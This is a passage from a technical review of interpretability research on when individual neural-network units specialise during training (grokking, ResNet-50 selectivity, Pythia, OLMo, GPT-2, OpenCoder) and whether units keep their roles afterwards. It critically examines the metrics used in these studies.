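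ReLU students with spare units did not match the teacher's units one-to-one. Every student unit kept some overlap with the teacher's units, probably because a sum of ReLU units is easy to rewrite as a different sum of ReLU units. The 2026 theory for ReLU units describes the most probable solution given the data, which gradient descent from small random weights may not reach, so this result does not necessarily contradict it. One-to-one specialisation therefore depends on the task, the activation function and which weights the training adjusts.

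### A trained network whose units can be read

The first section's example, adding two numbers modulo 113, has no teacher network, but researchers can still work out exactly what the units do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units in its MLP on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Here too, accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped around epoch 10,000, long after the network had got all the training pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

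The network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and a candidate answer c receives the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is 1 for the correct answer. One frequency isn't enough to single that answer out. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network added up the scores for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, out of a possible 56.

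Most units responded mainly to a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues approximated each unit's activation over all pairs by a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency. For 433 of the 512 units, the polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance. The outgoing weights of the 44 units in the group for frequency 14 also affected the scores almost only at that frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 units with their fitted polynomials raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

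### Progress measures and their timing

A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that changes gradually while a mechanism is forming, before the behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues built two from the five frequencies. For the restricted loss, they kept only those frequencies and a constant term in the network's scores and measured the loss, which falls when the addition mechanism works by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which rises when the network switches from memorised answers to the mechanism.

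| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The mechanism was thus forming for about 8,000 epochs while the test loss barely changed. Test performance jumped in the cleanup phase, when weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, these networks did not grok.

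These measurements describe the whole network. The count of 433 single-frequency units comes from the finished model, so it doesn't show when each unit settled on its frequency. The weights into and out of the layer became concentrated on a few frequencies mostly during cleanup, which suggests that much of the narrowing in single units may also have happened late.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, did follow the units over time. They used a simpler two-layer network with 512 ReLU units and addition modulo 23, which has 11 frequencies. To measure how far a unit had specialised, they took the list ν of its Fourier coefficients, which give the strength of each wave in its weights, and computed

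Σν⁴ / (Σν²)²

This measure is 1 if a single coefficient is non-zero and 1/n if n coefficients are equal and the rest are zero. Its average over units was tracked during a run with a quarter of the pairs held out. While the network memorised, all the frequencies in a unit grew, but at different speeds, so one became larger than the rest. Weight decay then pruned the others while the test loss fell sharply. Around step 10,000 a slow final stage began, and test accuracy rose gradually towards 100%. A unit therefore starts to favour one frequency before the network generalises, but loses the others only as the test loss falls.

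### How a unit gets its frequency

He and colleagues also explain why one unit ends up with frequency 3 and its neighbour with frequency 7. A unit's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. At each frequency, the incoming weights form a wave with some phase φ and the outgoing weights a wave with phase ψ. The mismatch

D = 2φ − ψ

controls what happens next: the wave's growth depends on cos D and its rotation on sin D. A wave with D near zero grows quickly from the start, whereas one with a large mismatch must first rotate into place. Growth also speeds up with size, so the frequency that starts out strong and well aligned leaves the others behind. In the finished network, ψ is twice φ for every unit, as this account predicts.

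He and colleagues find that when the initial weights are small, units in the modular-addition network hardly influence each other early in training, unlike in the committee machine, where a unit specialises because of what the other unit does. Frequencies compete separately within each unit, and 512 units are enough to cover all 11 frequencies. The derivation assumes a squared activation function, z², and training on all pairs, but the paper's ReLU networks also end up with single-frequency units.

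*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which units grow independently but also affect one another, in two-layer networks that start from very small weights. A tiny unit changes direction much faster than it grows, so it first turns towards whatever would best reduce the current error, with almost no effect on the output. Once it has grown large enough to affect the output noticeably, the loss drops and the remaining error changes. The units that are still small then turn towards whatever would best reduce that remaining error. An activation log would show little during the first stage, because a small unit's activations stay close to zero, but a log of weight directions would show the unit turning.

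They tested this on addition modulo 20, with numbers encoded as a mix of three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5. Groups of units learned the waves in that order, and the loss fell in steps. The minimum wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the wait eight times as long, other things being equal. In the standard encoding, which He and colleagues used, all frequencies are equally strong, so each unit's random start determines which one it learns. In Saad and Solla's case of a teacher with unequal units, the most useful role is likewise filled first.

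Other work shows limits to how far the result for one network generalises. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that transformers can solve modular addition with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, so a progress measure designed for one may not fit the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other group operations, for which these simple Fourier waves are not enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers who explained grokking as competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism predicted, and then found, networks that lose their ability to generalise.

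### What carries over to large networks

The argument about identical units also holds for large networks. Adam can't separate two identical units either, because it gives equal updates to equal weights with equal gradient histories. The loss curve may also be an unreliable guide to when units specialise in large networks, since they could specialise while the loss is flat or only after it has fallen a long way.

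A more serious obstacle is that a language model has no teacher network to compare it with. In the committee machine, R lists every role a unit could take. In a language model, researchers can measure only how a unit responds to the concepts in the probe set, so a unit that specialises in something else will look unspecialised. Progress measures have a similar limitation. Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies of the finished network before they could compute the restricted loss at earlier checkpoints, and they point out that their measures can't predict when the jump will come. For most of a language model's abilities, nobody has worked out the finished mechanism in comparable detail.

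Many units in large networks also lack a clear role. Even in the modular-addition transformer, which had only one task, 79 of the 512 units fell short of the 85% criterion. In Goldt and colleagues' student networks, some units share a role, and some ReLU units overlap partly with every teacher unit. A mechanism can also be spread across many units. Honarvar impaired learning in a small transformer by suppressing a few directions that each involve many units.

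The optimiser affects the timing more than the outcome, as far as these experiments show. Both modular-addition studies used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and still obtained single-frequency units. But Saad and Solla's plateau times assume plain gradient descent, where weights move slowly when gradients are small. Adam rescales gradients, so weights can keep moving at a normal pace even where all gradients are small. The formula for τ therefore can't be used to estimate how many steps a language model needs before its units separate, which has to be measured from checkpoints.

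## When do specialised units appear in image and language models?

Many of the early measurements come from image networks, because labelled pictures make it easy to score what a unit responds to. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues marked the regions of each picture where a unit was most active and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the regions overlapped enough. They repeated the test on snapshots of a scene-recognition network and found that detectors for objects and parts of objects began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, or roughly one pass through the training images. They saw no sign that units became texture detectors before becoming object detectors.

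### Class-selective units in ResNet-50

A simpler score needs only one class label per picture. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their unit is a channel, meaning the output of one filter averaged over all positions in the image. For each channel they computed a selectivity index,

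SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the channel's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest its mean activation on all the others. A channel that averages 3 on one breed of dog and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. So does one that averages 0.03 and 0.01, because the index ignores strength. And since μ_max is the largest of 1,000 averages, each over only 50 test photographs, a channel with no real preference still scores a little above zero.

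ResNet-50 has four groups of layers, numbered modules 4 to 7 in the study. Selectivity rose sharply in all of them during the first epoch. In modules 4 to 6 it then fell for a few epochs and slowly levelled off, while in module 7, next to the output, it stayed high. The final averages were about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5, 0.4 in module 6 and 0.7 in module 7. To time the rise more exactly, Ranadive and colleagues saved the network every 1,000 batches and found that selectivity had already risen after 2,000, about a fifth of an epoch. In the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, however, only modules 6 and 7 showed the early peak.

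### Whether the network needs them

Several earlier studies had found that removing class-selective units from a trained network does surprisingly little harm. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised selectivity during training. Their networks still worked with much less of it, and were sometimes more accurate. These results left open why networks develop such units at all. Ranadive and colleagues suspected that the units matter only at the start of training.

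They first tested this by ablation. At different epochs, they set a module's channels to zero one by one, starting with the most selective or in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell relative to the intact network at that epoch. In modules 4 and 6, removing selective channels did more relative damage in the first epochs than later, though the trend was less clear in module 5. Random removal did about the same damage throughout training, and in all three modules it did more damage than selective removal at every epoch. Selective channels in the early and middle layers were therefore never the most important ones. In module 7, removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

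The second test used Leavitt and Morcos's penalty, which adds a multiple of the average selectivity index to the loss. Ranadive and colleagues applied it to modules 4 to 6 with a multiplier of 20.

| Penalty in force | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, kept on | Clearly lower, with no full recovery by epoch 60 |
| From the start, removed after four epochs | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
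| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, kept on | Close to the unpenalised network |

Suppression does harm only when it includes the first epoch, which is good evidence that this period is special but weaker evidence that selective units are the reason. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9 (ln 1,000), and an average selectivity of 0.35 would add a penalty of 7, about as large as the classification loss. Perhaps any disturbance of that size in the first epoch would have hurt. An equally large penalty on an unrelated property would test this, but the experiments did not include that control. The second row of the table also shows that missing the early peak does no lasting damage once the penalty is removed.

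The results fit Leavitt and Morcos's better than the titles suggest. In the later study, a penalty with a multiplier of 1 made little difference even when applied from the start of training. Leavitt and Morcos had reported serious damage from multipliers beyond about 1 to 5, depending on the network and data, but they mostly kept the penalty on throughout. The later study adds that much stronger suppression is nearly harmless if it begins after the first epoch. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also made networks learn less well.

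Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective units appear early because the network is then almost linear. The activations of early and late modules were much more alike in the first epochs than afterwards, so the late layers may pick up crude class information from the early ones. This would explain why early layers carry class information, but not why that information is concentrated in single channels rather than spread over many.

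### Following one coordinate through a sparse language model

Text has no single class label per input, so studies of language models need other scores, such as the number of different tokens that excite a unit. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) used this score in *TopK Language Models*, with models they had designed to be easy to follow. After every layer except the last two, these models keep the 64 largest of the residual stream's 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates and set the rest to zero.

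Rotating this residual stream, unlike an ordinary one, would change what the model computes, so it makes sense to ask what coordinate 894 responds to. All layers read from and write to the same stream, so the coordinate has one index at every depth as well as at every checkpoint. (It is still not a hidden unit of an MLP, the sense of "unit" in most of this report.)

To measure how narrow a coordinate is, Takahashi and colleagues take its mean activation on each token of the vocabulary and divide by the total, which gives shares p. The token entropy is then

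H = −Σ p ln p

A coordinate that responds equally to 8 tokens scores 2.1, and one that responds equally to the whole vocabulary of 32,000 scores 10.4. In finished 24-layer models, the sparse coordinates averaged 6 to 7, equivalent to responding equally to between 400 and 1,100 tokens. Coordinates in the early layers of an ordinary model averaged 9.3 to 9.5, equivalent to 11,000 tokens or more. The typical sparse coordinate is much more selective than an ordinary one, but it still responds to far more than one word.

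A second score, semantic entropy, is based on the tokens that excite a coordinate most. It is the entropy of the similarities between each pair of those tokens, measured with the model's own token vectors. It was 3.0 to 3.7 in the sparse models and 4.3 to 4.4 in the ordinary one. Takahashi and colleagues read a low value as a sign that the tokens are related in meaning. But the score depends on how much the similarities vary, not on how high they are, so a set of equally unrelated tokens would also score low.

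During training, the lower end of both entropies fell in the last sparse layer, so the narrowest coordinates became narrower. The researchers followed only one coordinate in detail, number 894, which responds to the token "work". Up to step 1,000 of 20,000, it did so only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. When the researchers added a constant to it in layer 22, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a power plant and a huge engine, which only loosely matches "work".

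The models start out dense and become fully sparse only at step 4,000, so the tightening constraint could partly explain when this response spread through the layers. Sparsity also reduced performance, which Takahashi and colleagues play down. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smaller 24-layer model scored 31% against 56% for its ordinary counterpart, and guessing gets about 25%. One coordinate in a model that performs this much worse is weak evidence about when ordinary language models specialise.

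### Units that matter for rare words

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) studied ordinary models, mainly Pythia, and chose units by their effect on the loss instead of their response to inputs. They fixed each unit in the last MLP layer at its mean activation, one at a time, and measured the average absolute change in the loss on 25,088 tokens of web text. They kept only correctly spelled English words from the rarer half of the vocabulary. Because they used the absolute change, a unit counted whether fixing it made the prediction worse or better.

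They then ranked the units by this effect. Over a middle range, the effect Δ falls with rank r along a power law,

ln Δ ≈ −κ ln r + β

With κ = 0.5, for example, the fourth-ranked unit would have half the effect of the first. In Pythia-410M, about 11% of units followed such a line, and 87% fell below it and had almost no effect. The top 1.7%, about 70 of the layer's 4,096 units, were above the line. Liu and colleagues call this group the plateau and its members rare-token neurons.

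At early checkpoints there was no plateau, and the power law described the top units too. As training continued, these units gradually rose above the power-law line and the plateau widened. Liu and colleagues don't report the step at which this began, and because the change was gradual, any starting step would depend on the size of deviation chosen as the threshold.

Their "three phases" are ranges of rank at one checkpoint, not periods of training. The possible "phase transition" is the sharp break between units of neighbouring rank, where the power law ends and the steep drop begins. The curves also compare whichever units hold each rank at the time. The top unit at step 100,000 may not have been near the top at step 10,000, so the curves show that the layer becomes more unequal but not when any particular unit took on its role.

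In a follow-up, *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) repeated the ranking with common tokens and found a smooth power law without a plateau in both Pythia and GPT-2 models. The plateau for rare tokens is therefore unlikely to be an accident of ranking noisy scores. They also used a stricter definition of rare tokens, the least frequent 15% after discarding the very rarest tokens, which behaved erratically. With that definition, the plateau contained about 1% of the units.

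### The three phases of OLMo-2

*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) reports the most abrupt changes. It covers 28 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7.3 billion weights trained on 3,896 billion tokens, and similar series of checkpoints from an older OLMo model and from LLM-jp, whose training text is roughly half Japanese and half English.

The phases below appeared only in languages that the model had learned well. They appeared in both languages for LLM-jp and only in English for the OLMo models.

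At each checkpoint they took three measurements. The first was accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The second was how well a late layer's activations on written descriptions of film scenes predicted the brain scans of six people who had watched those films. The third was a score for each MLP unit. They recorded the unit's activation at the last token of each question and fitted a linear model to predict this activation from the correct option. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out questions.

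Up to about 10 billion tokens, accuracy and the match with the brain both rose, which Nakagi and colleagues attribute to the models starting to follow the instructions. From then until about 300 billion tokens, accuracy stopped improving and the match with the brain fell. After that, accuracy and the unit scores rose steeply, and the match recovered slightly. For OLMo-2, these two points come at 0.3% and 7.7% of training.

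Single units appear to become specialised in the last of these periods. The scores of units in the later layers rose from 302 billion tokens to 1,259 billion, and again by 3,896 billion. Units that scored high on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, also tended to score high on ARC, the larger set to which ARC-Easy belongs. The correlation across the units of layer 25 was 0.864. Correlations with CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, were only about 0.03.

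The same units may score high on both MMLU and ARC at least partly because both ask for a letter, rather than because the units hold knowledge for both exams. CommonsenseQA asks for a digit, so a unit that helps the model output "B" would score high on MMLU and ARC but be of no use for CommonsenseQA. Nakagi and colleagues mention answer format as one possible factor. It can't fully explain the pattern, because HellaSwag, a set of sentence completions, also asks for a letter, and its correlations with MMLU and ARC were only moderate.

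This score can also mislead about when units specialise, because it depends on the model's accuracy. A unit that is always active when the model is about to answer B scores about zero while the model's answers are no better than chance, since the model then answers B equally often whatever the correct option is. Once the model gets most questions right, the same unit scores high, although it responds exactly as before. Some of the rise in unit scores may therefore reflect the rise in accuracy. Scoring units against the letter the model gives, rather than the correct one, would separate specialisation from accuracy.

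### Units that several networks share

Another approach avoids choosing concepts or tasks. If networks with different seeds all develop a unit active on the same inputs, that unit is unlikely to be a product of chance. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, matching units by the correlation of their activations across 100 million tokens. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had earlier matched units by correlation in image networks.

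A high correlation alone proves little, since with tens of thousands of candidates some unit will usually match fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline. For unit i of one model, the excess correlation is

excess(i) = average over the other models of [ max ρ(i, j) − max ρ(i, j′) ]

where j runs over the units of the other model and j′ over random mixtures of the units in each of its layers. If single units had no special status, a random mixture would match unit i just as well and the excess would be near zero. A unit is universal if its excess is above 0.5, a limit that Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis.

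By this definition, 1,253 of the 98,304 units in GPT-2 Medium and 4.16% of the units in GPT-2 Small are universal. Most have a clear interpretation. Some are active on words that begin with a certain letter, one is active after a comma, and others are active in medical texts. Universal units tend to be inactive most of the time and strongly active occasionally, and they have unusually large weights.

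Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the idea to checkpoints of five GPT-2 Small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of training, using 5 million tokens. They compared one reference model with each of the others separately, so a unit counts in a comparison if it closely matches just one unit in the other model. The table gives the average share of universal units at three thresholds.

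| Share of training completed | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 75% | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the 0.5 limit, the share at a quarter of training was already 83% of the share at three quarters. Most of the increase must have come before the first measurement, so the study shows only that universal units appear at some point in the first quarter. (Most of them also stay universal, as the next section explains.) The choice of limit affects the share far more than training does. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share at every checkpoint, so many units are close to the limit and could cross it after a small change.

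To see whether the model uses these units, Nandan and colleagues set all of them to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The change was large at every checkpoint, and universal units in the first layer had by far the greatest effect. They report that removing all the non-universal units changed little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 Small hardly needs 95% of its MLP units, which is difficult to believe. Readers would need to know the size of the control sets before relying on the comparison. The controls should also match the universal units in weight size, because removing units with large weights is likely to do more damage whether or not other networks share them.

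### Comparing the dates

On a common scale, the first signs of specialisation are far apart.

| Units | Network | First sign | Share of training | Nearby checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-selective channels | ResNet-50 | Within 2,000 batches | About 0.2% | Every 1,000 batches |
| "Work" coordinate | TopK model | By step 1,000, in lower layers | 5% or earlier | – |
| Units that track the correct option | OLMo-2 | After about 300 billion tokens | About 8% | 78,000 steps apart |
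| Universal units | GPT-2 Small | Before step 100,000 | Under 25% | 100,000 steps apart |
| Rare-token units | Pythia | Gradual | No date | – |

The percentage of training completed is a questionable measure for such comparisons. Step 1,000 of the TopK model comes after about 1 billion tokens, which is 5% of its short run but would be 0.03% of OLMo-2's. In the three-phase study, the last phase begins near 300 billion tokens in all three main models, which is 8% of training for OLMo-2, 11% for the older OLMo model and 24% for LLM-jp. If development depends on the number of tokens, each stage falls at a smaller percentage of a longer run, even when units develop in the same way.

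The agreement between those three models is less impressive than it looks, because Nakagi and colleagues chose checkpoints at similar token counts. In each series the checkpoints are at most 10,000 steps apart up to step 72,000, or about 302 billion tokens, and the next one is near step 150,000. The last phase begins at this gap in all three models, so a rise spread over 300 billion tokens would look like a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints, and a difference of 200 billion tokens between the models could go unnoticed.

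Plotting training on a logarithmic axis also makes the change look more sudden. Suppose a score rises steadily by 1 point per 100 billion tokens. It gains 0.27 points between 3 and 30 billion tokens, and 27 points between 300 and 3,000 billion. Both stretches have the same width on the axis, so the curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply, even though the rate is constant. Given this effect and a unit score that depends on the model's accuracy, there is little reason to think that the units of OLMo-2 changed suddenly.

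The evidence for a real jump is stronger for ResNet-50. The checkpoints are dense, and selectivity rises and partly falls again within a few epochs. Neither wide checkpoint spacing nor a logarithmic axis can produce that pattern. A single unit's specialisation can also accelerate. In the committee machine of the previous section, a unit's specialisation towards one role grows exponentially, so most of the visible change comes at the end.

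But the curve for ResNet-50 is an average over many channels. It would climb smoothly whether each channel jumped from 0.2 to 0.6 at its own random moment in the first 2,000 batches or all the channels rose slowly together. Recording each channel's index at every checkpoint would show which happened. The blocks of ResNet-50 have about 15,000 output channels, so at 4 bytes each this would take about 60 KB per checkpoint.

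## Do units keep their roles after the model's behaviour has settled?

Neuroscientists use the term representational drift for a change in which neurons carry a piece of information while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Driscoll and colleagues (2017) described this drift in the parietal cortex, and Rule and colleagues (2020) found that information about a task can stay readable from a population of unstable neurons. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) describes recordings from the piriform cortex in which the response to an odour resembled the original less and less from day to day, although identification of the odour remained stable. Responses to familiar odours drifted more slowly.

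Units in an artificial network may change during training simply because the network is still learning. To find drift, researchers need to pick an ability that has stopped improving and track both the units that support it and how much the model relies on them.

### A code model whose carrier sets keep changing

Wilam did this for OpenCoder-1.5B with 35 checkpoints, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens, all saved while the learning rate was constant. He had predicted in writing that the carrier sets of most constructs would settle within this period.

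To measure behaviour, he used places where Python's grammar determines or narrows down the next token. For instance, a colon must follow "for x in y". Only 16 of the 169 constructs have such places, which gave 24 series of losses. Up to 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training, the loss fell in 15 series, stayed flat in six and rose in three. After that, it was flat in 20 and rose in four. Where the grammar determines the token, the loss was about 0.09 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), or a probability of about 91% for the correct token.

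Only a narrow part of the model's behaviour had settled, and the model had not fully learned these constructs. Its loss when predicting the name of a loop variable that reappears in the loop body fell from about 6.0 to 2.5 nats over training, which is still well above what is achievable. The overall loss on the training text also kept falling.

The table adds a reading at 84 billion tokens to the ablation results given earlier, again relative to removing random sets.

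| Tokens seen | Extra loss, median of 16 constructs | 95% interval | Constructs whose carriers did more damage than all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 0.02–0.14 | 2 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 nats | 0.03–0.66 | 8 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 nats | 0.10–0.70 | 8 |

Wilam concludes that the model depends increasingly on the current carriers while the behaviour they support stays flat. The evidence for this increase is good for the first 4% of training but weaker afterwards, because the last two intervals largely overlap and the count stays at eight. A safer conclusion is that the dependence did not fade. The size of the effect also depends on how he standardised the activations. With one baseline for all token positions, the final figure is 0.73.

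Meanwhile, the carrier sets never stopped changing. The table shows turnover beyond the noise floor of 0.16.

| Distance between checkpoints | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.54, at 4 billion tokens | 0.19, near 84 billion |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | 0.40, at 84 billion | 0.30, near the end |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | 0.53, at 84 billion | 0.35, near the end |

Units change roles more slowly as training goes on, whatever the distance between the checkpoints compared. But even near the end, about 2,200 of the 7,373 units that carry a typical construct are replaced within 5% of the run, which is more than noise explains. The same slowing appears in the units' full profiles, which don't depend on a cut-off.

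Wilam tested whether the final model still relied on the old carriers, with the new ones merely responding as well. The test removed the carriers found at 84 billion tokens, only 14% of which were still in the current set, from the final model. This raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random sets did (interval −0.01 to 0.42), but by 0.28 nats less than removing the current carriers did. The old carriers had therefore lost much of their importance, though the test, on 14 constructs, was too small to show that they had lost all of it.

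### Units that leave and come back

In Wilam, units left a construct's carrier set about 18 million times between neighbouring checkpoints. In 57% of cases the unit was back in the same set at some later checkpoint, compared with 17% for other units that were outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps. However, the complete sets never recurred. For 167 of the 169 constructs, each checkpoint's set was most similar to that of a neighbouring checkpoint.

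Wilam therefore describes a lasting pool of units that can carry a construct, with training repeatedly drawing a different sample from it, which rules out switching between a few fixed sets. But the comparison with other units probably exaggerates how much the pool differs from them. A unit that has just left the top 5% is often only slightly below the cut-off, while most other units outside the top 5% are far below it and would need a much larger score increase to enter. Matching the two groups by their current scores would show how much of the difference remains.

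Some of the change also looks more like continued learning than aimless drift. OpenCoder uses different tokens for "for" on an unindented line and "for" on an indented line, although both begin the same kind of loop. At the first checkpoint, the two tokens' carrier sets shared 44% of the units that they could have shared given the noise, and at the last checkpoint they shared 59%. This share rose for all twelve constructs that have two such tokens, so their carriers were gradually becoming less specific to the token and more specific to its grammatical role.

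The study covers one model, one run and one schedule, and uses generated Python prompts. Wilam's planted settlings showed that his corrected rule was unlikely to miss an abrupt settling but could detect a gradual one only up to about 500 billion tokens. Carrier sets might therefore have been settling slowly during the last three quarters of training. If so, one would expect turnover to decline steadily.

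### Neurons behind facts in OLMo-7B

An even higher turnover appears in a different kind of measurement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, scored units of OLMo-7B by their effect on the answer instead of their response to the input. If x is the residual stream and v is the vector that a unit adds to it, the unit's importance for the correct word w is

I = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

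They used 906 prompts such as "The capital of {} is the city of", with a country in the gap. Some prompts ask for facts, some ask for the first letter of a word, and others test associations between occupations and gender.

The researchers compared the most important 1% of units at each checkpoint with those at the next. The Jaccard index peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000. These values equal 18.5% and 9.3% on the overlap measure used for the code model, so at least four fifths of the top 1% changed between consecutive checkpoints. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 1%. The decline after step 70,000 may not mean that turnover sped up, because the later checkpoints seem to be further apart.

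Removing the top 1% of units cut the share of prompts with the correct word among the model's ten best guesses by 96% on average. The units were therefore important when the researchers selected them, though the researchers did not compare them with random units.

The study did not use a second set of prompts to measure how much turnover comes from noise. In the mixture-of-experts study discussed earlier, changing only the text replaced 26–42% of the most important neurons. If the noise in OLMo-7B is similar, it would explain a considerable part of the turnover but not all of it.

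It is also unclear whether the model's knowledge had settled. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked factual accuracy over 40 snapshots of a version of OLMo-7B. Accuracy first reached 80% at the fifth snapshot for facts about places and at the fourteenth for facts about names, and it fluctuated more for names. Some of the turnover among fact neurons may therefore have happened while the model was still learning.

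### A small set of units for verb agreement

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* gives the clearest evidence that some units keep their roles. It follows how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1b got 99% of the test pairs right at step 2,000 and 95% at the end of training, so it learned agreement within the first 2% of the run.

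The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that mattered enough by two measures. Let G be the average log of the probability ratio between the correct verb and the wrong one. Then

necessity = (G − G_mean) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

where G_mean is the gap after replacing the units' activations with their averages, G_swap is the gap after replacing them with their activations on the same sentence with the other subject ("key" for "keys"), and G_other is the gap when the model reads that other sentence. All four gaps are scored for the verb that suits the original sentence, so G_other is normally negative.

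For example, the finished model has a gap of 3.48 on one sentence and −3.48 on the other, a difference of 6.96. Swapping the activations of a circuit of 18 units and one attention head (a component that carries information between positions) changed the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, a shift of 5.77. The circuit's sufficiency is therefore 5.77/6.96, or 83%. To compare checkpoints, the researchers ranked the units at the subject noun by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, then took just enough of the top-ranked units to bring both measures to at least 50%.

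| Step | Units in the set | Also in the previous set | Share of the previous set that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 87% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 52% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 5% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 29% |

The study divides the number of shared units by the size of the smaller set, which gives 70 out of 83 for the first comparison and makes the units look stable from the start. Dividing by the size of the earlier set, as in Wilam's turnover, shows that most of the original 555 left within 3,000 steps. The set sizes are estimates, interpolated between powers of two. Both calculations show a lasting core, since 18 of the 21 units in the set at step 18,000 were still in it at the end.

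These units kept responding to the subject's number, but the path from the units to the verb changed. Early in training, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the information. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important one, and by the end most of the relevant units acted through it. A unit can therefore keep its response while another part of the model takes over reading it, and activation logs would not show this change.

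The researchers repeated the analysis on ten seeds of the smaller pythia-410m, and the leading head changed in six. In eight seeds, either the earlier or the later set of units again mostly contained the other. The two exceptions had sudden jumps in the loss during training. In one of these, none of the 12 units from step 50,000 were among the 30 units at the end, even though the model kept its ability to make verbs agree. A model can evidently replace the whole core without losing the behaviour, at least after a disturbance.

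### Persistence of larger parts and of universal units

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, also studied Pythia-1B, but followed attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Their prompts differ in the role of the missing word. In "The courier delivered the package to the", the missing word is a destination such as "office". When the prompt ends in "with the" instead, it is an instrument such as "truck".

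A circuit counted as consolidated once the Jaccard index between its most important parts at successive checkpoints reached 0.6 and stayed there for at least two steps of the checkpoint series. The circuits for instruments and locations consolidated at training step 128, the one for times at step 5,000 and the one for beneficiaries at step 50,000. The connections kept changing until the end of training.

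The very early dates may be unreliable. Removing the circuit for instruments reportedly did consistent harm already at step 32, but the agreement study found the same model below 2% accuracy until step 512. Even if the dates are right, they don't show that any units kept their roles. An MLP block in Pythia-1B has 8,192 units, and they could all exchange roles while the block as a whole stayed equally important.

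Universal units, those with a close match in a model trained from another seed, seem more stable. Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of the universal units in GPT-2 Small were still universal at a later checkpoint, compared with about 5% if universality were reassigned at random. The share was above 90% in layers 10 and 11, near the output, and lower in the middle layers.

This shows that the unit still has a close match, but not that it still responds to the same inputs. The unit and its counterpart could both change, or the unit could acquire a new counterpart. Correlating the unit's activations at the two checkpoints would show whether it does, and those activations were already available. Units that appear in several runs are also likely to be more stable than average, because something other than the random start must favour their roles. The result does not show what happens to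 the other 95%.

### How far the results conflict

The studies' results differ less when they are all expressed as the share of units in a set that are still in it at a later checkpoint. All of these figures, including the one for the code model, contain measurement noise.

| Units | Chosen for | Distance | Share kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code constructs, OpenCoder-1.5B | Strength of response, top 5% | 20,000–30,000 steps, late in training | About 54% | 5% |
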